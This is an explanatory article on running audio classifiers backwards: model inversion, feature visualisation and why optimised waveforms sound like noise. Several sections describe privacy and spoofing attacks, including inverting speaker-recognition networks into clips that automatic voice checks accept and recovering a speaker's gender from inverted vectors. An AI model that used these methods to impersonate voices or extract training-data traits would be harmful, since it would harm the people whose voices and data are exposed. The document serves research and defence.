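# Reconstructing sounds from audio classifiers: model inversion, feature visualisation and perceptual plausibility

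## What does it mean to run an audio classifier backwards?

An audio classifier is a program that labels recordings, such as by the word spoken, the speaker, the instrument or the bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from many labelled recordings instead of following rules written by a person. Running such a classifier backwards means starting from the answer and searching for a sound that produces it. The researcher keeps the trained network fixed, adjusts an input until a chosen part of the network responds as intended, and then plays the input back.

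Engineers run an audio classifier backwards to find out what it learned from its training data. Privacy researchers do it to see whether an outsider could recover a person's voice from a model trained to recognise that person. Some hearing scientists do it to compare networks with human listeners.

### From a recording to a score

Our running example is a small classifier of spoken commands that receives one second of sound and returns a score for each of 35 words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a dataset of 105,829 short recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers, most of whom used their own phones and laptops. *End-to-end Keyword Spotting using Xception-1d* (Vallés-Pérez, Gómez-Sanchis and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on those recordings that picks the right word about 96% of the time. Four people each labelled roughly a thousand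 clips and got about 94% right.

A microphone measures air pressure, and at a sampling rate of 16 kHz the recorder stores 16,000 measurements a second. This list of numbers, the waveform, is the classifier's only input. At 16 bits each, a measurement can take 65,536 values, so the number of possible one-second clips is about 77,000 digits long. Nearly all of these clips sound like static. Speech makes up a tiny fraction of them, and training determines the network's behaviour only on that fraction. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, make the same point about image classifiers, whose behaviour away from natural images is essentially unspecified. Much of the trouble with inversion comes from this unspecified behaviour.

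Many classifiers work from a spectrogram instead, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Software makes one by sliding a short window along the waveform, say 400 samples long (25 milliseconds) and moving 160 samples at a time, and applying a Fourier transform to split each window into frequencies. One second of sound then gives 98 windows, each with 201 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz in steps of 40 Hz. For each frequency in each window, the transform returns a magnitude, the strength of that component, and a phase, its position in its cycle at that moment. A magnitude spectrogram keeps the magnitudes and discards the phases.

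Some of the phase information that a magnitude spectrogram discards is inaudible. Flipping the sign of all 16,000 samples changes the waveform but leaves the magnitude spectrogram exactly the same, and nobody can hear a difference. Turning the spectrogram back into sound is harder, because a loudspeaker needs a waveform and phases that don't fit together sound smeared or metallic. People usually use a vocoder for this, a program (now mostly a neural network) that turns a spectrogram into a waveform.

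A mel spectrogram also merges the 201 frequencies into fewer bands, perhaps 40, with spacing that roughly matches how people perceive pitch. One common formula is mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. Neighbouring bands are then about 45 Hz apart at the bottom of the range and about 500 Hz apart at the top. The mel spectrogram reduces one second of sound to 98 × 40 = 3,920 numbers and loses fine detail in the high frequencies, as well as the phase.

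Behind the input sits a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that just turns negative values into zero. Each of these little calculators is a unit and its output is its activation. The weights in the sums are what training adjusts. The last layer produces the class scores, one number s_c for each word c, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

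p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_c exp(s_c)

An embedding is a vector of numbers that summarises a stretch of sound. The network produces it in a late layer, often the one just before the scores. Clips that the network treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Speaker recognition relies heavily on embeddings. In *Introducing Model Inversion Attacks on Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Pizzi, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) attacked a network that summarises a voice in an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

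### Moving the sound instead of the weights

During training, the software shows the network a clip with its correct label and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. It then works backwards through the layers to find how L would change if each weight rose slightly. That set of derivatives is the gradient, and every weight takes a small step against it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

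where η sets the size of the step. The clip stays fixed and the weights move. Inversion carries the same backward calculation one stage further, past the first layer and into the input. For the word t this gives 16,000 derivatives, one per sample, each of them the effect on the score of raising that sample a little:

x ← x + α · ∂s_t/∂x

Now the weights stay fixed and the clip changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) draw the same contrast in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The researcher repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

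If the classifier's score were a single weighted sum, s = w·x + b, the gradient would equal w for every x. Each step would add more of w to the clip, and the finished sound would be the classifier's complete template. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current x, so each step depends on where the last one landed. The search ends at a local peak, and a different starting sound may lead to a different peak, so people usually start from random noise and run the search more than once.

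The search also needs the weights or a substitute for them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) tried estimating the gradient without the weights, by slightly changing the input numbers and observing the output. This takes roughly two queries per input number at each step. For face images of about 10,000 pixels, they estimated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days on their two networks with hidden layers. A one-second clip at 16 kHz would need about 32,000 queries per step.

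### Three objectives

So far the search has raised the score of one word, but the same method can optimise any value the network computes. Nearly all the work uses one of three objectives.

**Class inversion** picks a target class t and minimises

1 − p_t(x)

Fredrikson and colleagues used this loss function on faces, with an optional term for anything else the attacker knew, and Pizzi and colleagues used it on voices. Minimising it produces an input that the classifier assigns to the class with near certainty. When the class is one person, this is close to finding out what that person looks or sounds like, which is why the method interests privacy researchers. The command classifier's "yes" class contains 4,044 recordings from many people, so the method could at best produce a typical "yes". Recovering a particular training example is a different task. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) do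 this for images in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, by searching for a set of examples that would account for the trained weights instead of using class scores.

Optimising a clip to raise the probability of "yes" can work without adding any evidence for "yes". Suppose all 35 scores are 0, so that "yes" has a probability of 1/35, or about 3%. Lowering the other 34 scores to −10 raises that probability to 99.8%. Simonyan and colleagues optimised the raw score for this reason, and their images were less distinct when they tried probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from raw scores, but suggest that this is because softmax is hard to optimise through. The derivative of p_t with respect to s_t gives that explanation some support, since it equals p_t(1 − p_t), which is close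 to zero when p_t is near 0 or 1.

**Activation maximisation** looks for the input that drives a chosen unit hardest. It maximises

h_i(x) − λR(x)

where h_i(x) is the activation of unit i, R(x) is a penalty on unlikely inputs and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The unit can sit anywhere in the network. It can also be the raw score of a class, in which case the result is a close cousin of class inversion. The penalty is there because many units respond more strongly to the same pattern played louder, and without a limit the search would just turn up the volume. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, held the overall size of the input fixed, and Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a multiple of its squared size. Neither rule favours speech over static, provided both carry the same energy. A rule that does is a stronger prior, the general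 name for any constraint or learned model that favours some inputs over others before the classifier comes into it.

**Representation inversion** starts from a real recording x₀. With F(x) standing for all the activations at some layer, it minimises

‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖ / ‖F(x₀)‖

A value of 0 means a perfect match, and a clip that produces no activation in the layer would score 1. The purpose is to learn what the layer keeps of the recording and what it discards. The recording x₀ is itself a perfect match but reveals nothing about the layer, so the search starts from noise and finds a different clip with nearly the same activations. The layer ignores whatever differs between the two clips, and this is called an invariance.

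If x₀ is a recording of a woman saying "yes" in a kitchen, inverting an early layer should bring back the word, the voice and the hum of the fridge. At a late layer, the hum may be gone and the voice may be somebody else's, if the network has discarded those details while identifying the word. The result may not even resemble a voice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call these synthesised matches model metamers. They point out that in a network that runs strictly forwards, a difference lost at one layer cannot reappear at a later one. A good enough match at any layer therefore carries through to the final decision.

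Mahendran and Vedaldi write representation inversion and activation maximisation as one formula, a loss plus a penalty for unnatural-looking inputs, and switch between them by changing the loss.

### Where the methods came from

Almost all of these methods began with images. Researchers were optimising the inputs of early neural networks well before deep learning. Erhan and colleagues named activation maximisation, working with networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and even smaller patches of photographs. To their surprise, nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern. Simonyan and colleagues then applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 categories, trained on 1.2 million photographs. A year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) introduced representation inversion for deep image networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*.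 From the 1,000 numbers near the end of one such network, they produced five visibly different images for which those numbers were nearly the same.

The privacy research developed separately. Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from models trained to recognise 40 people, using only a name and access to the model. They asked online workers to pick the person out of a line-up. The more skilled workers got close to 95% right, but only for the simplest model, which had no hidden layers. The two deeper networks gave blurrier faces and worse results. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia later judged that attempts to invert neural networks had produced nothing convincing, and proposed using a generative model.

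In 2017, Olah and colleagues ranked methods for getting recognisable images by how strongly they constrain the result, from no constraint, through penalties on fine-grained noise and then learned priors, to examples from the dataset. Work on audio came later. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a classifier that recognised the 35 commands from mel spectrograms. Pizzi and colleagues describe their 2023 attack as the first model inversion on audio.

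"Model inversion" can mean different things in the two lineages. In privacy research, it means recovering a typical input for a class, or other information about the training data. Some of the vision literature, including work by Olah and colleagues, uses the same term for representation inversion, which means reconstructing an input from its activations.

### Plausible and faithful

A reconstruction can be good in two ways. It is perceptually plausible if it sounds to people like something that could have been recorded, and it is faithful if it reflects what the examined network responds to. Listeners can determine whether a sound is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful takes experiments on the network. A sound can have either property without the other, as a couple of invented cases show.

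Suppose the command classifier recognises "six" only by the hiss of its two s sounds. A researcher couples it to a speech generator that can only produce clearly spoken words, and searches the generator's output for the clip with the highest "six" score. The search returns a plausible, natural-sounding clip of a person saying "six". The vowel and the k came from the generator, and silencing them would not change the score, so most of the clip is unfaithful to what the classifier learned. Someone who only listened to it would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the whole word.

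Suppose that most of the training clips of "stop" went through the same audio compressor, which left a faint, regular pattern of gaps in the high frequencies, and that the network learned to rely on those gaps. A search with no prior might return a second of static with the same gaps in it. Nobody would hear speech in that clip, but it is faithful to what the network learned, because cutting the same gaps into recordings of "go" makes the network label them "stop". The clip is much more useful to an engineer than a natural-sounding "stop" because it exposes a fault in the training data.

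Any result of an unconstrained search is faithful in a weak sense, because the network does respond to it. This includes results made of adversarial structure, which are patterns that strongly change a network's output but mean nothing to a listener. People usually also want to know whether the same pattern drives the network's response to real recordings, which is why the "stop" case needs the experiment with the recordings of "go".

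Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise natural results or faithfulness to the network when the two conflict. Olah and colleagues hold that useful visualisations require some kind of prior, though they warn that with a strong learned prior it may be hard to tell what came from the network. Feather and colleagues deliberately left priors out of their main experiments because they wanted to know whether networks share the invariances of human perception, and a constraint that makes the results seem natural would hide the differences they were looking for. They also note that it isn't obvious what penalty to use for sound.

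## What comes out when the waveform itself is optimised?

The simplest inversion adjusts the waveform's samples directly, without penalising unlikely sounds or using a generative model to produce likely ones. Pizzi and colleagues tried this on a speaker-recognition network, which assigned up to 90% of the resulting clips to the right person, though listeners may not even hear them as speech.

Few others have published anything similar. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey, cites only Pizzi's work in its passage on inverting audio models. The rest of the evidence comes mostly from musicians and from researchers who optimised sounds for single filters, and nearly all of it is based on their own listening.

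### An attack on a speaker recogniser

The target was SincNet, a network that takes raw audio 3,200 samples (200 milliseconds) at a time. Its first part works like a bank of filters, each passing one range of frequencies. A second part turns the filtered sound into a d-vector, the speaker-recognition term for a voice embedding. A single final layer turns the d-vector into a probability for each of the 462 speakers in the training data, a collection of recorded sentences called TIMIT. The trained network gets fewer than 1% of test sentences wrong. Pizzi and colleagues assumed the attacker has the weights, for instance because the recogniser runs on a phone.

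Their standard attack is the class inversion that Fredrikson and colleagues used on faces. It minimises the cost 1 − p_t, where p_t is the model's probability for the target speaker t. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the cost falls below a chosen threshold or is at least as high as all of the last few costs. It returns the clip with the lowest cost found.

A 200-millisecond window holds about one syllable, so a longer clip needs many windows. The paper's new method, sliding model inversion, overlaps these windows. It first inverts samples 1 to 3,200 of a random clip and writes the result back into the clip. Then it moves 500 samples along and inverts samples 501 to 3,700. The first 2,700 of these come from the previous result and only the last 500 are still random, but the search can change all 3,200. The method repeats this step along the clip, so a sample in the middle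 goes through six or seven searches. One second of sound takes 26 searches, compared with five for windows laid end to end. The 26 searches have to run in order because each needs the previous result.

Overlap made a large difference. The best standard run produced clips that the network assigned to the right speaker for 253 of the 462 people (54.76%), and the best sliding run did so for 418 (90.48%). Random guessing would get about one right. Pizzi and colleagues listened to the clips and found that the recordings did not necessarily sound like speech and would not fool a person. They might still get past an automatic voice check with nobody listening.

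Pizzi and colleagues think the overlap helps because part of each window already resembles a speech waveform, which is a little odd given how the clips sound. Another explanation is that the gradient of a probability vanishes near 0, which can stall the search on a window that the network gives almost no chance of being speaker t. A sliding search gets new random signal at every step, and once one window succeeds, the next starts with 84% of its samples from a clip that the network already assigns to t. If this is right, a standard search on the raw score s_t should close much of the gap, but the paper does not include that test.

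### The starting signal

The starting clip mattered even more than the overlap. The table shows the share of the 462 speakers for whom the inversion succeeded, and the average distance between the d-vectors of the successful clips and those of the same speaker's real recordings.

| Starting signal | Standard: success | Sliding: success | Standard: distance | Sliding: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
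| All ones | 0.4% | 5.4% | 0.800 | 0.696 |
| All zeros (silence) | 0.6% | 8.9% | 0.792 | 0.720 |
| Brown noise | 5.8% | 31.8% | 0.676 | 0.681 |
| Someone else's speech | 6.3% | 22.7% | 0.751 | 0.696 |
| Average of many speech clips | 33.6% | 56.1% | 0.750 | 0.707 |
| Speech with some white noise | 52.6% | 90.3% | 0.779 | 0.757 |
| White noise | 54.1% | 88.3% | 0.798 | 0.757 |
| Random values, Gumbel distribution | 54.8% | 89.8% | 0.797 | 0.748 |
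| Random values, Laplace distribution | 54.3% | 90.5% | 0.793 | 0.752 |

Starting from real speech gave worse results than starting from static, even though speech is already the right kind of sound. Mixing 15% white noise into the speech raised the sliding result from 22.7% to 90.3%.

The three random starts at the bottom of the table are similar. Independent random values have energy spread evenly over all frequencies, whatever their distribution, so Laplace and Gumbel noise are both white noise, apart from a constant offset in the Gumbel case. The starts that did badly have little energy at high frequencies. A constant has none, and brown noise and speech are both strongest at low frequencies. The search may therefore need a start with some high-frequency energy to succeed. Pizzi and colleagues also tried blue and violet noise, which have most of their energy at high frequencies, but the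 paper doesn't give the figures, which would help test this explanation. They also tuned the step size separately for each start, so small differences between rows are hard to interpret.

*Audio style transfer* (2017) reports the opposite, based on informal listening. It describes a related optimisation, which tries to give one recording the texture of another. The results were much more meaningful when the optimisation started from the recording being altered than from random noise.

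The two findings are compatible. Gradient steps usually change a sound only as far as the objective requires, so much of the starting clip survives. A search that starts from speech will probably end with something like speech, whatever the network has learned. The starting signal therefore acts as a prior, and anything in the result that was already in that signal is not evidence about the network. White noise adds the least recognisable content, so it is a good starting point for studying the network, though a poor one for producing a pleasant sound.

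### Distance as a substitute for listening

Pizzi and colleagues use the success rate in the table to show whether the clip fools the network, and the d-vector distance to represent similarity as a human listener would judge it. The second use seems unjustified, because the d-vector comes from the network under attack. A small distance means only that this network represents two clips similarly, and people might still hear them as different. The sliding attack reduced the distance for nearly every start, but Pizzi and colleagues still did not think the clips sounded very close to the original speakers.

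The average distances cover only the successful clips, so the 0.800 for a standard search from all ones is based on two speakers, while the 0.752 for Laplace noise is based on 418. The two measures also disagree, since a standard search from brown noise gave the smallest distance in the table but failed for 94% of speakers. The paper reports how far apart two recordings of one speaker are (0.19 on average) but not how far apart two different speakers are, so a reader can't tell whether 0.75 is nearer to the target than a stranger's voice would be. Fredrikson and colleagues used a better test for their faces, asking people to pick the person out of a line-up.

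Successful clips lie about four times as far from a speaker's real recordings as those recordings lie from each other. The network assigns a clip to speaker t if t scores higher than the other 461 speakers, which can happen even when the clip is far from any real voice.

### Inverting the speaker vector

In a second experiment, Pizzi and colleagues removed everything before the final layer and searched for a d-vector, rather than a sound, that this layer would assign to the target speaker. They found one for every speaker. A vector of zeros was the best starting point this time, and the resulting d-vectors were on average 0.84 from the real ones, further than any of the inverted clips.

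A perfect score is unsurprising here because, with one layer left, each speaker's score is a single weighted sum. A search that starts from zeros builds up the target speaker's weights minus some of the other speakers' weights, so it more or less reads out what the last layer stores about each person.

Even so, the inverted vectors appeared to reveal the speaker's gender. Pizzi and colleagues compressed the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which they vary most, and trained a simple classifier to tell men from women. They show the result in a plot but give no accuracy figure. One would have helped, because 326 of the 462 speakers are men, so a classifier that always answered "man" would be right 71% of the time. If the result holds, a model can leak a fact about a person through a reconstruction that nobody could recognise as that person.

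Their last experiment tested whether an inversion could produce a convincing fake voice. They gave the inverted clips and vectors to an existing speech synthesiser that imitates a voice from an embedding, and judged the output themselves, case by case. The vectors did not produce recognisable speakers. The sliding clips produced "a few good quality spoofed audio samples" that resembled the person. This is weak evidence, since the synthesiser produces speech in some voice whatever embedding it receives, and they knew whom they were listening for. A few resemblances among many attempts could also be luck. A blind comparison with fakes made from other speakers' inversions would have shown whether the resemblance was real.

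### Single filters and units

A class score depends on the whole network, so optimising one filter at a time should give simpler sounds and show where in the network the problems start. A filter is a small set of weights that a layer applies at every position along its input, and the usual objective is to maximise its average activation over the clip. The idea came to audio from DeepDream, a 2015 image technique. Ardila, Resnick and colleagues (2016) made the first attempts in *Audio Deepdream*, using a music network that works on raw audio, and judged that the main problems were much further from being solved in audio than in vision.

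Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification*, studied how easily an outsider could copy a speaker classifier by querying it, and used filter visualisation to see which of its features were specific to the task. Their network takes about one second of raw audio. The search starts from uniform random values and keeps every sample between −1 and 1, which limits how loud the clip can get. It runs in five rounds of 100 steps, and each round works on a clip 1.8 times as long as the last, from about a third of the network's normal input to about three times that length. Lengthening the input between rounds is a DeepDream method for adding detail. In images, it enlarges a pattern that the next round refines. If the audio version stretches the waveform in the same way, each enlargement also lowers every pitch by about ten semitones.

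The first-layer filters gave very simple patterns, often a single frequency band. Afonja and colleagues checked one of these filters by playing pure tones to the network. It responded to particular frequencies, with small extra peaks at harmonically related ones. Fourth-layer filters gave broader and more complex patterns. The paper plots all of these patterns but does not report what they sound like.

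They also trained the same design on two speech collections and tried to pair up filters that gave similar sounds. The pairing worked poorly from the fourth layer on, which they attribute to deeper features being specific to the speakers in the training data. A separate experiment supports this explanation. Ready-made weights for the first layer helped an attacker to copy the network whatever task they were trained for, but weights for later layers helped only if they were trained on the original speakers. The failed pairing is weaker evidence, because deep filters might give a different sound on every run. Comparing two runs on the same filter would have tested that.

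Bisig and Wegner did the most systematic listening, in *Deep Dream for Sound Synthesis*. They trained two small raw-audio networks, with four and eight layers, on each of three collections: everyday sound events, musical instruments and Mandarin speech. They then optimised a sound for every filter in all six networks, starting from white noise and running 2,000 steps. First-layer filters always gave steady, strongly pitched sounds with little noise. Second-layer filters gave short bursts. Deeper filters gave more complex and noisier sounds, even though Bisig and Wegner removed everything above 12 kHz at each step, which they had found crucial for reducing noise.

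The clean result in the first layer is expected, because optimising the waveform for a single weighted sum recovers the weights, here repeated along the clip. This is not guaranteed in deeper layers.

Bisig and Wegner hoped to hear the training data in the results, and called it "surprising and somewhat disappointing" that they mostly could not. The speech networks produced sounds with steady loudness and a changing spectrum, while the instrument networks produced sounds with changing loudness and a steady spectrum. No sound clearly reproduced the character of the recordings. The networks have only 300,000 to 400,000 weights so that the search could run live on stage, and larger ones might do better.

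*Immersions* (Herrmann, 2019) is also a system for live performance, but it uses a much larger network. The network was trained without labels on 40 hours of house music or 200 hours of classical piano, by predicting which of several continuations belongs to a piece. It takes in a spectrogram-like picture of the sound, but Herrmann made the conversion from waveform to picture a layer of the network, so the gradient runs back to the waveform.

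Herrmann's searches can begin from silence, noise or a drum loop. Inaudible changes were sometimes enough to produce the activation, so the drum loop could satisfy the objective and still sound the same. To counter this, Herrmann made the search harder by shifting the clip in time, changing its pitch slightly, hiding random regions of the picture and removing noise from the result. The demonstration clips come from these restricted searches, and no listening test accompanies them. In a related project, *artificial ear*, HfG Karlsruhe generated clips for dozens of musical genres and warned that they "may not even sound like music to us".

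The most speech-like results are in *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021), a blog post on wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook trained on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech. The network produces 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The experiments maximised one of these numbers, or units, at one moment while discouraging its neighbours and encouraging silence elsewhere. For units in the early transformer layers, the author heard "faintly speech-like" sounds and wondered whether they were parts of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Maximising a unit over the whole clip gave chaotic sounds with some repetition and an eerily human quality.

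Those are one listener's impressions, and the search didn't quite optimise the waveform directly. It adjusted the strengths of frequencies instead of individual samples, and divided each strength by its frequency, so a step of the same size changed low frequencies far more than high ones. Because speech has most of its energy at low frequencies, some of the faint resemblance may come from this scaling. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much.

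### Recognisers in 2026

Newer recognisers, trained on far more voices than SincNet (2018), also accept directly optimised waveforms. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. One of its comparison methods adjusts a three-second waveform directly, estimating the gradient from the recogniser's similarity scores, without access to the weights. With no limit on how much the waveform could change, all five recognisers accepted the result as the target speaker for all 100 target recordings, even at a strict threshold.

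Acceptance doesn't tell us how the clips sound, but a clip that captured the person's voice ought to pass other recognisers too. Hwang and colleagues fitted waveforms to an estimate of the target's embedding in one recogniser and tested them on the other five. At the more lenient threshold, four of the five accepted between 0.3% and 6.4% of the clips. The fifth, whose training data overlapped with the first recogniser's, accepted 34%. Poor estimates can't be the main reason for the low rates, because a speech generator that Hwang and colleagues had trained to turn embeddings into voices used the same kind of estimate and got 62% to 92% of its clips accepted. Most of what the direct search put into the waveform apparently worked only on the recogniser it was fitted to.

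## Why do the results sound like noise?

Several causes make an optimised waveform sound like noise. Some follow from simple arithmetic and affect any classifier with thousands of inputs. Others come from a particular network's architecture or training, so a different design can weaken them. The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others, and most of the careful experiments used images rather than audio.

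### Most of the sound is unconstrained

Suppose a network turns one second of sound, 16,000 samples, into an embedding of 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of the samples. Matching a target embedding then means solving 512 equations with 16,000 unknowns, so the clip can change in at least 15,488 independent directions without affecting the embedding.

A gradient search never moves the clip in any of those directions. If A is the matrix of weights and e the target embedding, the search minimises ‖Ax − e‖², and the gradient is

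2Aᵀ(Ax − e)

The search can only change the clip by adding a combination of the 512 rows of A, so any part of the starting clip outside the span of those rows remains. White noise has the same energy, on average, in every direction, so about 97% of its energy (15,488 of 16,000 directions) is in parts the search cannot change, and the finished clip is mostly the original noise. A single class score constrains the clip even less, leaving 15,999 directions free.

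In a real network the gradient changes with the clip, so a long search can move in more than 512 directions. The prediction is still fairly accurate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures until a standard image classifier's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to an unrelated target picture. The results tended to look more like the starting picture than the target. Feather and colleagues started from white noise and matched the late layers of two word-recognition networks, and the results sounded like noise.

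The results also depend on which directions a network responds to, as well as how many, so counting equations can't be the whole explanation. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained classifier, one that had learned from inputs altered to mislead it, the results resembled the targets.

### Small changes that add up

Take a detector that gives a one-second clip the score s = w·x, where each of the 16,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. Raise every sample with a positive weight by 0.001 and lower every other sample by 0.001. Each change now pushes the score up, and the total is

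16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.16

If each change is instead up or down at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is √16,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.0013, which is about 126 times smaller. Both changes are equally faint. If the samples run from −1 to 1, a change of 0.001 is 60 decibels below the loudest possible sound.

This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε moves the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. A network can therefore respond weakly to random hiss but strongly to equally loud hiss that fits its weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains this geometrically. In high dimensions, a random input is nearly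 perpendicular to the weights, so a small change is usually enough to move it across the decision boundary.

The optimiser produces spread-out patterns because the gradient of this score is w, which has an entry for every sample, so each step changes the whole clip. Spreading the change also raises the score the most for a given energy (the sum of the squared changes). The aligned change above has an energy of 0.016. Putting all of that into one sample would change it by 0.126 and raise the score by only 0.0013. A single click would need a height of 16 to raise the score by 0.16, which is far outside the permitted range.

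A spread-out pattern doesn't have to be noise, as the steady, pitched sounds from Bisig and Wegner's first-layer filters show. Deeper in a network, a narrow change can also have a large effect. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that altering one frequency is often enough to change an audio classifier's answer. The result is noise only if the gradient looks like noise to people, and it often does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The most effective small perturbation, which follows the signs of the weights, raised that to 99%, and nobody looking at it would connect it with 3s and 7s. The arithmetic explains why such tiny changes have large effects, but not why they are meaningless to people.

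It also assumes that a deep network behaves almost linearly over small distances. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it does, because engineers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. Changing each test image by one gradient step made their digit network misclassify 89% of them.

Audio networks vary more in how close they are to linear. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) compared one-step and ten-step attacks under the same limit on the change to each sample. If a network were linear, the extra steps would make no difference. A linear model fits the classifier of urban scenes reasonably well, as one step changed its answer for 84% of clips and ten steps for 92%. It fits the classifier of the 35 spoken commands badly, where the figures were 9% and 46%.

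### Strides and pooling

Most networks shrink the signal as it passes through the layers, for example by using a stride. A filter with a stride of 4 produces an output at every fourth sample, so a 16 kHz waveform becomes 4,000 numbers a second, which can only represent frequencies up to 2,000 Hz. Higher frequencies turn up as lower ones, an effect called aliasing. At this rate, tones at 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 Hz all produce the same pattern, apart from its strength and phase.

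The usual remedy for aliasing is a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above the new limit before downsampling. Most networks don't have one built in. They could learn one, but Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers.

The same thing happens in audio. Cosme-Clifford (2026), in *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models*, fed synthetic mixtures of tones to the encoders of three systems that compress or generate sound. Between 31% and 35% of the tones merged with others, and the strides alone predicted the merging with a correlation of about 0.99. These encoders are not classifiers, but classifiers that take raw waveforms often use the same kind of strided filter.

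Because of aliasing, several different tones can activate the same unit, and the backward pass of an inversion tends to add all of them. To carry a gradient back through a stride of 4, the software puts three zeros between neighbouring values and applies the filter in reverse, as *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) explains. Inserting the zeros copies a 1,000 Hz pattern to 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 Hz at equal strength. The filter weakens some of the copies, but unless it is a good low-pass filter, the gradient will contain high frequencies that come only from the stride.

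A stride greater than 1 can add a tone to the gradient. For example, a filter with weights 1 and −1 and a stride of 2 takes the samples in pairs and subtracts the second from the first. The gradient of the summed outputs is +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, which is a tone at 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that a 16 kHz recording can hold. With a stride of 1, every sample except the first and last would be added once and subtracted once, so its gradient would be zero. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) works through a similar example for images, where the pattern is a checkerboard. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that the same patterns also appear in the gradients during training and so affect the learned weights.

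If a filter is shorter than its stride, some samples get no gradient through it and can keep their starting noise. Two common image networks contain single-pixel filters with a stride of 2, which pass a gradient to only a quarter of the pixels. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) traces noise in reconstructed images to these missing gradients.

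Max-pooling, another way to shrink the signal, keeps only the largest value in each group. During backpropagation, the position that held this value gets the whole gradient and its neighbours get zero, which makes the gradient spiky. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compares max-pooling with average pooling in image networks and identifies max-pooling as a primary source of high frequencies in the gradient.

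In networks for raw audio, uneven amplification may also contribute to the noise. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023), in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio*, show that a layer of random filters amplifies some inputs much more than others, especially when the filters are long and the sounds are periodic, as is typical in audio. A gradient search moves fastest in the directions that a layer amplifies, whether or not they matter to a listener. However, their theory describes untrained layers, and training may even out some of the differences.

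The mechanisms in this group are well understood, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the noise in inverted audio they cause. They can't easily account for all of it, because a stride of 4 on its own favours a pattern that repeats every four samples, which people would hear as a 4,000 Hz whine rather than a hiss. Still, when Feather and colleagues modified an image network to reduce aliasing, people found its metamers easier to recognise.

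### Confident answers to static

If the training data contains no static, training doesn't lower the network's confidence on it, and a softmax over 35 words still assigns them probabilities that sum to one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with 10,000 images of random noise and a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98% of the images, the network gave some digit a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these answers was 93%. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit only reduced the 98% to 68%. About 45% of the false answers were "5" and none were "8", so a search that starts from noise probably has to change its input much less to reach some classes than others.

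Adding noise to the training data is only a partial fix. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier that rejected random noise every time, but a single gradient step could still turn noise into an input that fooled it. This matters for audio because some sound classifiers have noise classes. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026), three classifiers of everyday sounds mostly assigned Gaussian noise to noise classes, although one labelled digital silence "Music". Such classifiers usually label ordinary static correctly, but the digit experiment suggests that they could still mistake static for another sound after a search has adjusted it.

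The search can also stop too early because the output saturates. A sigmoid turns a single score into a yes-or-no probability and, like softmax, flattens out near 0 and 1. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 and about 0.000045 at a score of 10, some 5,500 times smaller. Once the output is this close to 1, the clip practically stops changing. A clip that started as noise and needed only a few small aligned changes to get there therefore still sounds like noise.

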